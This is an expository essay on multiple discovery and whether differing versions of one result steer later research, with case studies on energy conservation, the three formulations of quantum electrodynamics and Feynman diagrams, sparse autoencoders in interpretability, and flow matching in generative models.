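# Whether independent versions of one result steer different follow-on research

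## When two results count as the same, and how a version could steer later work

Multiple discovery happens when two or more groups reach much the same result without relying on each other. The usual examples are Newton and Leibniz on calculus, and Darwin and Wallace on natural selection. Sociologists and historians have argued for about a century over what these cases show about the origins of discoveries, but they have paid less attention to what happens afterwards. Twin papers, which separately report the same multiple discovery, rarely use the same wording or tests. Follow-on research (later work that uses, extends or tests the result) might therefore take a different direction depending on which paper people read.

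The relation between heat and mechanical work is one example. Julius Robert Mayer, a German ship's doctor, began thinking about heat and the body after he sailed for the Dutch East Indies in 1840 and noticed that his shipmates' venous blood was unusually red. In 1842 he published an argument that linked falling, motion and heat, and he estimated that a weight falling about 365 metres can warm an equal weight of water by one degree centigrade. James Joule, in Manchester, started from electric motors and wanted to know how much work he got for the zinc they consumed. In 1845 he reported an experiment in which falling weights warmed a container of water by turning a paddle wheel in it. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, give his result as 890 foot-pounds per pound of water per degree Fahrenheit. In Mayer's units that is about 488 metres, a third more than Mayer's own number,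 and the modern value of about 427 lies between them. Mayer had come to this quantity from physiology and Joule from engineering, so the question is whether physicists would have gone on to different work if they had read only Mayer's paper or only Joule's.

### Merton, Kuhn and Patinkin

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science holds thousands of multiples, his term for discoveries that several people made independently. He argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools are available and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it, and quite possibly several people will. He had made a stronger claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons, which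 only one person ever made, need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for instance, died with many of his findings unknown, and other people made them again. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton also took scientists' worry about priority as a sign that singletons would have been multiples if one person had not got there first.

Merton also answered the complaint that all but one of the discoverers wasted their time. A result has no effect on other scientists' work until they learn of it, and many published findings go unnoticed until someone makes them again. Several versions make it more likely that someone will notice, so he called multiples "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous". They also help to confirm that a result is true, although he conceded that people have sometimes arrived independently at the same error. This is a good argument against cutting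 off duplicate research, but it treats the versions as interchangeable. If they lead readers to different follow-on research, a second version has a benefit or harm that Merton's account leaves out.

The economist Matt Clancy collected counts of independent discovery in *How common is independent discovery?*, and they are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Clancy infers a chance of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where almost every team deposits its protein models in one database before publication, more than one team worked independently on about 2.9% of proteins. About 0.02% of US patent applications ran into a rival claim to the same invention.

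*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) supports Merton's view, using citation data on more than 40 million journal articles. It counts papers as multiples when they independently displace the same earlier reference, meaning roughly that later authors cite the newer papers and stop citing the old one. By that measure, breakthroughs usually come in groups. This finding and the protein evidence conflict less than they seem to, because being rival models of the same protein is a much stricter standard of sameness than being rival successors to the same paper, and a looser standard produces more multiples. The paper also found that its multiples are not independent of one another and that a few discoveries have very many versions, which does not fit Merton's preferred model, in which discoverers turn up independently at some average rate.

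The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that supposedly simultaneous discoverers may not have discovered the same thing. His 1959 essay on energy conservation discussed twelve pioneers who had each grasped parts of the idea within a few decades. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes his conclusion that this "is not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but the quick and untidy appearance of the pieces from which others soon put the theory together. The details in Bowler and Morus support Kuhn. Joule held that one force turns into another. William Grove, a Welsh natural philosopher, spoke of the correlation of forces, by which he meant that any of them can produce any other and that none is properly the cause. Michael Faraday believed in the conservation of force but rejected its conversion, since turning one force into another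 seemed to him the same as destroying it, and he made Joule revise the conclusion of a paper to reflect his doubts. "Energy" became the word for the conserved quantity only later.

Kuhn made a similar point about oxygen in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. Several chemists have a claim to discovering the gas, but they disagreed about what it was. Joseph Priestley thought it was ordinary air with something removed. Kuhn argues that this kind of discovery is complete only when theory has changed enough that the new fact is expected, which makes it hard to assign a date or a single discoverer.

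The independence of the energy discoveries is also in doubt. *Kuhn Revisited*, a July 2026 conference paper, widens the set of pioneers from twelve to twenty and finds that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. It also finds that Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 had more readers than historians had thought. If this is right, the best-known example in this literature is only partly a multiple discovery.

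In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed crediting an author with a discovery only if it was the author's central message, rather than whenever the text contained it. On that ground he denied that Michał Kalecki in Poland, or the Swedish economists of the Stockholm School, had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that the test neglects the established sociology of knowledge. The test could also deny credit to someone who published a result without stressing it, and an example in Whitty illustrates the problem. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about permutation groups in 1979, and most of it turned out to be in an 1870 treatise by Camille Jordan. Nobody had pursued it, probably because it was of little use until mathematicians could combine it with a classification of the finite simple groups. Merton would list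 Jordan as a discoverer whose result was overlooked, while Patinkin would first ask how much Jordan had emphasized it. Patinkin's test seems sound for judging influence, since readers mostly take up what an author stresses, but it is probably too strict for deciding who discovered what.

### Three standards of sameness

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the first long list of multiples, with about 150 entries. Critics complained that it was vague about what made two discoveries the same. At least three standards are in use, and two discoveries can count as the same under one but not under another.

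The strictest standard for counting two results as the same is proved equivalence, which requires a mathematical proof that each result follows from the other or that both give the same answers wherever they apply. This standard works only for results precise enough to prove things about. It also doesn't account for convenience, since one method may take a month to use when an equivalent one takes an afternoon.

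A looser standard is that two results do the same job, meaning that either could stand in for the other for some stated purpose. *Is Science Inevitable?* uses "functional equivalence" for something close to this, independent papers that build on the same idea to address similar problems. The purpose has to be stated first because the answer depends on it. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem on the largest possible flow through a network in 1954, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in his Bratislava thesis of 1956. The two results do the same job only for someone whose network falls under the restriction.

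Under the third standard, two papers count as one result when later authors credit them together. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* traces the idea to Susan Cozzens, who studied a dispute over credit in medicine and found that a field settles such matters collectively, in a way visible in its citations. Datasets of twin papers use this standard. Anyone can count joint citations, but citation habits also reflect courtesy and journal policy. When an editor prints two papers back to back, later authors have a reason to cite both, even if they have not compared them.

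Equivalent results do not always share a name. Around 1930, Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland, and Orrin Frink and Paul Smith in the United States, each found that a network can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines unless it contains one of two small forbidden patterns. The two statements are equivalent, but Frink and Smith reduced theirs to a one-line abstract, and mathematicians call the result Kuratowski's theorem. By contrast, textbooks now commonly use a joint name for Cook's theorem of 1971, a founding result on which problems are hard for computers. They call it the Cook–Levin theorem, after Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow, although Levin's result was, in Whitty's phrase, only "roughly equivalent".

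The standard a pair meets affects how much each version could steer later work. If the two results are exactly equivalent, later researchers miss no content by reading only one version, so any influence must come from presentation, tools or circumstances. If two papers merely share a citation, their shared core (what all versions have in common) may be quite small, and readers of each could learn different things.

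### Ways a version could steer

There are at least six routes by which one version might send later work somewhere that the other would not.

- Framing is the question that a paper presents its result as answering. Kuratowski wrote about a problem of curves in topology, Frink and Smith about irreducible non-planar graphs. A reader of the first would naturally go on to surfaces, and a reader of the second to other properties of networks.
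- Method and released tools make some next steps cheap. Whitty describes a conjecture about colouring networks that Tom Fowler proved in 1998 with heavy machinery from graph theory, and thinks that nobody is likely to look for a proof by other means. In machine learning the tools are code and trained models. A student who can download one group's software and would have to rebuild the other's will usually download.
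- The object studied sets what the next group can compare itself with. Mayer's starting point was blood, Joule's was a motor.
- An evaluation choice is the test by which a group decides that its method worked. Joule relied on a thermometer. Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physiologist who published his own version in 1847, argued that a breach of conservation would make perpetual motion possible, and then went through mechanics, electricity and living bodies in turn. People who adopt a test tend to improve whatever it measures.
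- The authors' reach covers reputation, position and luck. Helmholtz had to bring out his essay as a pamphlet because the leading German physics journal turned it down. Joule spoke at a meeting in 1847 with the young William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in the audience.
- Terms of access decide who can use a version at all. Cavendish's unpublished findings are the extreme case. Patents are another, since the patent system gives the rights to one team even when several had the idea.

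The best evidence on any of these routes concerns access, and it comes from wars. Clancy summarises work by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger on the First World War, which delayed the delivery of enemy journals by more than a year and nearly ended joint conferences. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Judging by the words in their titles, American papers before 1914 resembled those from Germany and its allies about as closely as they resembled other American papers. A gap then opened and widened each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American mathematicians did far less work than expected in fields that Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had developed in Moscow. So what researchers can read seems to affect what they work on, though war also changes funding and priorities. These comparisons also concern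 access to whole literatures, and the difference between two versions of one result is a much smaller influence.

### Three tests, and the trouble with common causes

To say that a version steered research is to make a causal claim, and it should pass three tests.

1. Difference: the work that follows one version differs from the work that follows the other, in some respect that one can name, such as topic, method or measure of success.
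2. Tracing: a documented path leads from the version to the later work. Reused code is good evidence, and so is an author's own account or a borrowed quirk. A bare citation is weak.
3. Counterfactual: without that version the later work would not have happened, or would have happened a good deal later or in another form.

Joule's influence on Thomson is a fair test case. British and continental work on energy clearly differed. Thomson and his British allies built a physics of energy around engines, efficiency and the telegraph, and they insisted that energy and the ether (the medium they thought filled space) were real. Helmholtz came to conservation of energy from muscles and animal heat, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem mocked the British version as physics of the factory. Joule's influence can also be traced. Thomson already accepted Sadi Carnot's theory that an engine does work by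 letting heat fall from a hot body to a cold one, with no heat lost. Joule's experiments implied that heat disappears when it does work. Thomson struggled with the contradiction for about four years, and the first law of his thermodynamics, published from 1851, restates Joule's claim.

The case weakens under the counterfactual test. Thomson came from industrial Glasgow, had an engineer brother, and had studied steam engines in Paris before he heard Joule speak. In Germany, Rudolf Clausius, an early reader of Helmholtz, published his own reconciliation of Carnot with the conversion of heat into work in 1850. Joule gave Thomson a specific problem, probably sooner than anyone else would have. But Joule is harder to credit for the practical, engine-minded character of British physics, which Bowler and Morus connect with the industrial culture of Victorian Britain. That culture had shaped Joule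 before it shaped his readers.

The common-cause problem arises when a prior plan, interest or resource explains both a group's version and its later work. Suppose a company has a very large language model that nobody outside can examine. Its researchers publish a method, try it on that model, and a year later publish a bigger study of the same kind. The second paper cites the first and reuses its code, so difference and tracing both look excellent. But the company might have done the second study whatever the first paper contained, because it already had the model and the money. Readers' existing interests can also be a common cause. If engineers prefer the paper with the engineering slant and then do engineering work, the paper may have affected only what they cited.

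Influence is also hard to trace when two results build on the same earlier work. Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, and Whitty traces both to a 2005 breakthrough by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. If later work resembles Zhang's paper, the resemblance could come from that paper or from the 2005 work.

This problem has no general solution, but some evidence is stronger than other evidence. Later work by outsiders is better evidence of steering than work by the original group, especially if the outsiders had seen both versions and had no earlier commitment to either. Plans for the later work that predate the paper are evidence against steering. The strongest sign may be an arbitrary detail, such as an odd threshold or a default setting, that later work uses only because one version did.

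Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, proposes using twin discoveries much as medical researchers use human twins. The idea is the same but the surroundings differ, so any difference in what becomes of the two discoveries must come from the surroundings. That design holds the version fixed to study the environment. Studying whether the version steers later work requires separating its effect from the environment's, which is difficult because the environment can influence both the paper and its reception. A famous university, for example, may explain both why a paper attracted followers and why it took the form it did.

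There is another reason that multiple discoveries have difficulty passing the counterfactual test. Clancy calculates that if an average idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of being published by someone else, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. Losing an average paper can therefore matter for a long time. But an idea that two groups reached at once was plainly within reach, unlike the average idea, and its next step may have been reachable from either version. In such cases, realistic steering often means influencing which extension came first and which measure of success became a habit.

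### Terms for the inside of a language model

One such pair comes from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. In autumn 2023, two groups published papers on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from a stack of similar blocks. The residual stream runs through the stack as one vector (a list of numbers) per token. Each block reads from it and adds to it, so by the later blocks it holds the sum of everything the earlier ones contributed.

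Each block has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token's vector separately through a layer of neurons, simple units that each output one number. A researcher who wants to look inside has to choose between the residual stream, which holds the accumulated state of the computation so far, and the MLP neurons, which reflect the work of one layer.

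Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that is meant to stand for one concept, such as French text or a question about dates. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, using overlapping directions. This is plausible because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. Features that overlap slightly will seldom be active together, so interference stays small. If the hypothesis holds, inspecting neurons one by one will miss much of what the network represents.

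Sparse dictionary learning is a way to look for the overlapping directions. An algorithm learns a dictionary, a large set of vectors that usually outnumber the data's dimensions, from many examples, so that each activation vector can be described as a sum of just a few entries. Using more entries per example makes the description more accurate but harder for people to read, so the algorithm has to balance the two. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary. It takes in an activation vector, activates a few of its hidden units, called latents, and approximately reconstructs the original vector from them. No one has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so each group has to decide what makes a dictionary good.

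## Quantum electrodynamics in the 1940s: three formulations proved equivalent

Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrically charged particles, gave infinite answers to reasonable questions in the 1930s. In the 1940s, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga in Tokyo, Julian Schwinger at Harvard and Richard Feynman at Cornell each found a way to get finite answers, and they shared the 1965 Nobel Prize. They could check their methods against experiment, because some of the numbers that a correct theory had to give had been measured. In 1949 Freeman Dyson published a proof that the methods were equivalent, yet physicists did quite different things with them over the next twenty years.

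### The infinities

Physicists calculate in quantum electrodynamics by successive approximation, starting with a rough answer and adding corrections. Each further correction carries an extra factor of the fine-structure constant, α, which is about 1/137, so the corrections should shrink quickly. In the 1930s, the rough answers were good, but the corrections came out infinite. One cause was that an electron interacts with its own field by emitting and reabsorbing light quanta, and the calculated energy of this interaction is infinite. An electron also disturbs the vacuum around it, which changes its apparent charge by a factor that also came out infinite.

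Physicists discussed two new measurements at a conference on Shelter Island, New York, in June 1947. The historian Silvan Schweber calls the conference the stimulus for many of the postwar advances. Willis Lamb had found that two energy levels of hydrogen, equal according to the existing theory, differ by about 1,000 megacycles in frequency units. Other results hinted that the electron is slightly more magnetic than expected. Feynman recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics* (1965), that Hans Bethe, his senior colleague at Cornell, estimated Lamb's number on a train soon after the conference. Nobody measures an electron without its field, so the measured mass already includes the field's contribution. Bethe used that mass in the equations and considered only how an electron in an atom differs from a free one. Physicists call this step,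 together with a similar one for the charge, renormalization.

Bethe's estimate ignored relativity. Subtracting one infinity from another can give almost any answer, and the safest way to get a definite one is to use covariant equations, which keep the same form for observers moving at different speeds.

### Three ways to set up the problem

Tomonaga worked with equations for fields. Ordinary quantum theory describes the state of a system at one moment and how it changes by the next, but observers in relative motion disagree about what counts as one moment. Tomonaga (1973), in *Development of quantum electrodynamics*, contrasted two older views of this subject. Werner Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli treated the electromagnetic field as a physical system like any other, while Paul Dirac thought of it as a means of observing particles. Tomonaga kept the field as a physical system but borrowed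 Dirac's device of giving each particle its own time. He gave every point of space its own time, so that a "moment" could be any suitable surface σ cutting across space-time. His equation describes how the state Ψ changes when one pushes that surface forward a little at a single point x:

i δΨ/δσ(x) = H(x) Ψ

H(x) is the energy of interaction between light and matter at the point x, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal one.

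Schwinger first transformed the existing equations to isolate the infinite self-energy in a separate term, which he could then absorb into the measured mass. That version was not covariant, but his second, in 1948, was, and it was based on the same equation as Tomonaga's. Its fields are operators, mathematical objects whose order of multiplication matters, and calculating with them takes long algebra. According to *Julian Schwinger*, a memoir by his former student Milton, Schwinger had already used the basic idea in a paper he wrote in 1934, at sixteen, and never submitted.

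As an undergraduate, Feynman had hoped to abolish the electromagnetic field and let electrons act on one another directly, after a delay. The theory failed, but it left him in the habit of thinking about whole paths through space and time. In his formulation, a particle has an amplitude, a complex number, for every path it could take between two points. The amplitude is proportional to e^(iS/ħ), where S is the action, a quantity calculated from the motion along the path, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Adding the amplitudes for all the paths and squaring the size of the total gives a probability. Feynman could not find a satisfactory sum of this kind for relativistic electrons, so he guessed rules from simpler cases and checked them against known results. He drew diagrams to keep track of the terms. A line in a diagram stands for an electron or a photon, a junction for an emission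 or absorption, and the whole diagram for an integral.

Tomonaga developed his approach in wartime Japan, out of touch with the Americans. Schwinger and Feynman were less independent of each other, since both had been at Shelter Island and Feynman took his programme for renormalization from Bethe. Milton reports that both men joined the high-energy and low-energy parts of the Lamb shift calculation incorrectly and got the same wrong number, and that their reputations then delayed Bruce French and Victor Weisskopf in publishing the correct one. Merton had allowed for such shared errors, but here the agreement between Schwinger and Feynman also made the error harder to correct.

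### What Dyson proved

Tomonaga's first two papers reached America in the spring of 1948. Dyson recalled in a Web of Stories interview that he took a Greyhound bus to Princeton later that year and wrote up "The Radiation Theories of Tomonaga, Schwinger and Feynman" there. Since Tomonaga and Schwinger already used the same equation, the main task was to connect it to Feynman's rules.

Dyson solved the equation by repeated approximation, which gives a series:

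S = 1 + Σ (−i)ⁿ/n! ∫…∫ T[H(x₁)…H(xₙ)] dx₁…dxₙ, summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here S is the S-matrix, not the action, and it turns the state of some particles long before a collision into their state long after it. T puts the factors in time order. The nth term covers n events at which a charged particle emits or absorbs light, and each factor H contains operators that create and destroy particles. For a given process, such as two electrons scattering, a combination of these operators contributes only if every particle created at one event either disappears at another or flies out at the end. A Feynman diagram shows such a combination, with a point for each event and a line for each particle. The combination's integral is the one Feynman's rules prescribe for that diagram. So rules that Feynman had partly guessed followed from Schwinger's theory, and people who preferred Schwinger's theory gained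 a shorter way to apply it. Dyson noted that the harder the problem, the more work this saved.

Dyson's proof showed only that the formulations give the same series of corrections, term by term. Those corrections are the numbers that physicists compare with experiment. Dyson described his treatment of higher corrections as a program rather than a finished theory. His second paper, *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics* (1949), gave rules for corrections of any order and showed that renormalizing mass and charge removes their infinities. It did not address electrons bound in atoms or whether the whole series has a finite sum. In 1965 Feynman still suspected that renormalization only hid the difficulty. *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* reports that most authors think none of this work changed the physics itself.

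The electron's magnetic moment provides the simplest check of the equivalence. In *On Quantum-Electrodynamics and the Magnetic Moment of the Electron* (1948), a letter dated December 1947, Schwinger calculated that the interaction with light increases the moment by a fraction α/2π, or 0.001162. The best measurements he could cite required an increase of 0.00118 ± 0.00003. *Calculation of the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron* (Styer, 2012) points out that in Feynman's version the same α/2π comes from one diagram, in which the electron emits a light quantum, interacts with the magnetic field, and reabsorbs the quantum. Students now usually learn the result through this diagram, although a University of Kentucky course page, *Physics 616 Quantum Field Theory I* (2017), still calls the result the Schwinger term and notes that Schwinger found it in a completely different way.

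### How the diagrams spread

Hardly anyone could follow Feynman when he presented the diagrams in the spring of 1948. *Drawing Theories Apart*, by the historian David Kaiser (2005), traces how they spread through published papers, letters and careers. Dyson did the most to spread them early on. He had learned the method from Feynman in person and taught it to other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They were postdocs on short appointments, and when they moved on they taught the diagrams to colleagues and students elsewhere.

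Very few people learned Feynman diagrams from print alone. Kaiser compared physicists' work before and after they met someone who used the diagrams. He found that whole departments without such contact did not use them, even years after full descriptions had been published. Theorists partly choose whom to visit, so some may have been about to adopt the diagrams anyway, but the before-and-after pattern makes this unlikely to explain most of the adoption. A small Soviet group, cut off by the Cold War, did learn from published papers. Its members could calculate in one standard way but did not pick up the improvised uses that spread among physicists in contact with one another.

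Physicists used Feynman diagrams differently in different places. Theorists around Norman Kroll at Columbia used them to keep track of successive corrections in electrodynamics, while Robert Marshak's group at Rochester applied them to mesons, the particles then thought to carry the nuclear force. Others adapted them to solids and nuclei, where many particles interact at once. Kaiser writes that with practice one can guess where a physicist trained from the way he or she drew the diagrams. Physicists also disagreed about whether the diagrams were pictures of real events or only a memory aid for long formulas.

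Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley took the diagrams furthest from quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived their rules. In the late 1950s and 1960s, he and his students studied the strong force, which holds the nucleus together, by reasoning directly from the structure of the diagrams. They concluded that quantum field theory had no future. Their S-matrix programme dominated research on the strong force in the 1960s but never reached a final form.

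### The later course of Schwinger's methods

This outcome would have been hard to predict in 1950. Schwinger was the more prominent of the two Americans. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes a spoof template for theory papers that a Copenhagen institute published in the early 1950s. The template opened with "According to Julian Schwinger", introduced a Green's function (a formula for how a disturbance at one point affects another) and cited Schwinger's unpublished lecture notes. Schwinger also supervised a great many doctoral students who became eminent, while Milton writes that Feynman had practically none.

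Schwinger kept rebuilding his own theory. By 1950 he had begun a third formulation, based on a quantum action principle from which both the equations of motion and the rules for operators follow. The Schwinger Foundation's *Julian Schwinger* credits him with functional methods, techniques for strong fields and field theory at finite temperature. It also credits him with groundwork for the theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, which his student Sheldon Glashow and others completed. Much of this work did become standard in field theory, though a foundation in his name has reason to be generous with credit. In the mid-1960s he began source theory, which starts from the sources that emit and absorb particles instead of from fields. His group later used it to calculate some sixth-order contributions to the electron's magnetic moment by hand.

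Few others followed Schwinger there. He never accepted quarks, both because nobody could isolate one and because he had a long feud with Murray Gell-Mann, who had proposed them. Feynman meanwhile helped to develop the theory of what protons are made of. *Feynman's War* (Galison 1998) quotes Schwinger's sour remark that Feynman's diagrams had brought quantum field theory to the masses. According to Merzbacher's 2006 review of Kaiser's book, the calculation of the electron's magnetism had by then reached eighth order, and Toichiro Kinoshita, who had started out in Tomonaga's circle, was evaluating 891 Feynman diagrams for it with Makiko Nio.

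### Feynman's claim and the rival explanations

In his Nobel lecture, Feynman argued that two theories can agree in every prediction and still be "not psychologically identical" for someone trying to go beyond them. To explain something new, a physicist has to change the old theory, and a change that looks small and natural in one formulation may look contrived in another. People who think in different formulations will therefore try different hypotheses. He recommended that students, as a group, know many formulations, in case the truth lay in an unfashionable direction.

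Feynman's own work is an example. In his early theory, two charges interact only when a light signal could pass exactly between them. He could relax that condition slightly by replacing an infinitely sharp function with a narrow peak, which made the electron's self-energy finite and kept the theory covariant. The same change is awkward to write in the usual moment-by-moment form because it links events at different times. When Bethe said in a lecture that a modification of this kind would settle the confusion over infinite masses, Feynman offered to bring him one the next day. But Feynman used the peak only as a calculating device and shrank its width to zero at the end. He also admitted that most of the ideas that had guided him, including the ban on self-interaction, were missing from the final theory. A formulation can therefore suggest an unusual change, but in this case the change led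 to a better method and not to a new law.

The simplest rival explanation for the later history is that the diagrams saved labour. Feynman told of a physicist named Slotnick who had spent six months calculating how an electron scatters off a neutron in two versions of meson theory, for the special case in which the electron is not deflected. Feynman said he did the general case in an evening. Such savings mattered, especially in American departments where student numbers and experimental data were growing very fast. But ease of calculation was not the whole reason, because Kaiser found that the diagrams did not spread through journals and that physicists kept using them where they gave no advantage. Theorists used them for the strong force, for example, even though it is so strong that successive corrections do not shrink, which removed the diagrams' original purpose. Kaiser attributes this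 partly to training, since the drawings resembled the space-time graphs that students already knew and the particle tracks they saw in photographs.

Teaching in person explains how Feynman's diagrams spread, but not why people chose to teach them, since Schwinger had far more students than Feynman. People probably chose them because they were quick to learn. A novice could learn to draw diagrams and get numbers from them within a few months, which suited a system that had to train many theorists at once. If so, the diagrams steered research because they were a practical method, and they need not have been better at suggesting new ideas.

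Chew's work is the best evidence for Feynman's stronger claim, the one about new hypotheses. His group drew its conclusions from features of the diagrams, and it is hard to see how anyone could have reached the same form of that programme from Schwinger's operators. Still, Kaiser stresses that the diagrams could be interpreted in more than one way. Dyson had used them to put field theory on a firmer footing, while Chew also drew on other sources, including a political commitment to democracy that he carried over into a "nuclear democracy" in which no particle is more fundamental than another.

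Physicists did not need Schwinger's formulation to discover the axial-vector anomaly, a case in which a symmetry of the classical equations fails in the quantum theory. Schwinger came close to it in a 1951 paper, which Milton says anticipated the anomaly. In 1969 Stephen Adler, and separately John Bell and Roman Jackiw, worked it out without Schwinger's methods, from a triangular Feynman diagram.

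## Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants: one training loss under three names

In September and October 2022, three groups released papers on generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images, sounds or other data. The models in all three papers start from random noise and gradually move it until it resembles data. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) called their method rectified flow in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022) used the name stochastic interpolants in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, and Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) used flow matching in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*.

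In their simplest form, the three methods train a network on the same loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and their training code differs by only a line or two. Convenience is therefore unlikely to explain why someone would follow one paper rather than another, which makes this a good case for studying the effect of framing alone. The three formulations of quantum electrodynamics were also equivalent, but Feynman's saved a great deal of algebra, so physicists had a practical reason to choose it.

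### How independent the papers were

Liu's group, at the University of Texas at Austin, released the first version of its paper on 7 September. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, at New York University, released theirs later that month, and Lipman's group, at Meta and the Weizmann Institute, released its paper in October. By then Lipman's group had trained models on large image collections, in one case for 475,000 steps. That work would be hard to plan, run and write up within a few weeks of reading another group's paper. In the final versions of their papers, Lipman's group describes the other two papers as concurrent, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden speak of "co-incident works".

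The three groups don't seem to have copied one another, but they started from shared earlier work that was already close to the result. In 2018, Ricky Chen, the second author of the flow matching paper, helped introduce neural networks that define continuous flows. Yang Song and colleagues later showed that a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, can be turned into a flow of this kind. Lipman had also co-written two earlier attempts to train flows with less computation, and Lipman and colleagues note that their first theorem also follows from a 2021 result by Stefano Peluchetti.

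The later two papers were revised after their authors had seen the competing papers, so some of the contrast between the framings may be deliberate.

### The shared loss

A flow assigns a velocity v(x, t) to every position x at every time t between 0 and 1. For an image, x is the list of all its pixel values. To generate an image, one draws noise at t = 0 and follows the equation dx/dt = v(x, t) until t = 1. Before 2022, the standard way to train a flow was to maximize the probability of the training data under it. This required solving the equation over the full time interval at every training step, which was too slow for large image collections.

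The new methods fix the journey in advance and only then train the network:

1. Draw noise x₀, a data example x₁ and a random time t.
2. Mix them: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.
3. Differentiate with respect to t. The velocity along this straight line is x₁ − x₀.
4. Adjust the network v to reduce the average of ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

Suppose the data are single numbers, with x₀ = 0, x₁ = 2 and t = 0.25. Then x_t = 0.5 and the target velocity is 2.

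The network receives only the position and the time, though, and other pairs can pass through the same position at the same time. With x₀ = 1 and x₁ = −1, the point is also at 0.5 when t = 0.25, but its target is −2. Under squared error, the best output is the average of the targets, weighted by how often each occurs. If the first pair is three times as common as the second and no others pass through, the network should output 1. In general, the best v(x, t) is the expected value of x₁ − x₀ among all pairs that are at x at time t.

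Neither pair moves at velocity 1, so it may seem odd that this is the right answer. But a generative model doesn't have to reproduce individual journeys. It only needs the whole crowd of points to have the right distribution at each moment. Liu and colleagues prove that it does by taking any smooth function h of position and asking how fast its average over the crowd changes:

d/dt E[h(x_t)] = E[∇h(x_t)·(x₁ − x₀)] = E[∇h(x_t)·v(x_t, t)]

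The second step works because ∇h depends only on where a point is, so we can replace the velocities of all the pairs at that place by their average. The equation holds for every h and also governs points carried along by v. The points moving along straight lines and those carried by v start as the same noise, so if the equation has only one solution, they have the same distribution at every later time, and at t = 1 it is the data distribution. The flow changes only which noise point ends at which data point. Its paths cannot cross as the straight lines can, because v gives one velocity at each place and time, so where two lines would cross, the points in effect swap destinations.

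Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden use physics to derive the same velocity, as the probability current at a point divided by the density there. They point out that this squared error stays above zero even for a perfect network, because the targets conflict, and they give an equivalent loss with a built-in check on convergence. Lipman and colleagues split the argument into two theorems. One shows that the averaged velocities produce the right distributions, and the other shows that training on individual pairs gives the same gradients as training on the averages, which nobody can compute directly.

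The published defaults differed slightly. Lipman's group left a tiny amount of noise, σ_min, around each data point, which makes the target x₁ − (1 − σ_min)x₀. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden mixed noise and data as cos(πt/2)x₀ + sin(πt/2)x₁, which in the example above puts the point at 0.77 with a target of 2.90. These differences disappear with the right settings. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023) shows that flow matching and the first round of rectified flow are equivalent when the starting noise is standard Gaussian, and *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants* (2024) gives the coefficients for which an interpolant recovers both. The shared core therefore meets the strictest standard of sameness, which is proved equivalence.

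### What each group added

Liu's group presented the loss as a way to solve the transport problem of turning samples from any one distribution into samples from another. The starting samples could be noise, or they could be photographs of human faces that the model turns into cats. The group wanted straight paths because a computer can follow one in a single step, whereas a curved path needs many small steps.

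The first trained flow follows curved paths. At t = 0 a noise sample could be paired with any image, so its average velocity points toward the mean of the data, and a single full step from any noise sample lands on that mean. Liu's remedy, reflow, runs the trained flow, records which image each noise sample produces, and trains a second flow on those pairs. The group proved that, within K rounds, at least one flow deviates from straightness by at most E‖x₁ − x₀‖²/K.

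The group judged success by image quality after one step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. One step of the first flow gave an FID of 378, and one round of reflow reduced this to 12.21. Training a further network to copy the second flow's output in one step reduced it to 4.85. With many steps, reflow made quality slightly worse because the second flow inherits the errors of the first.

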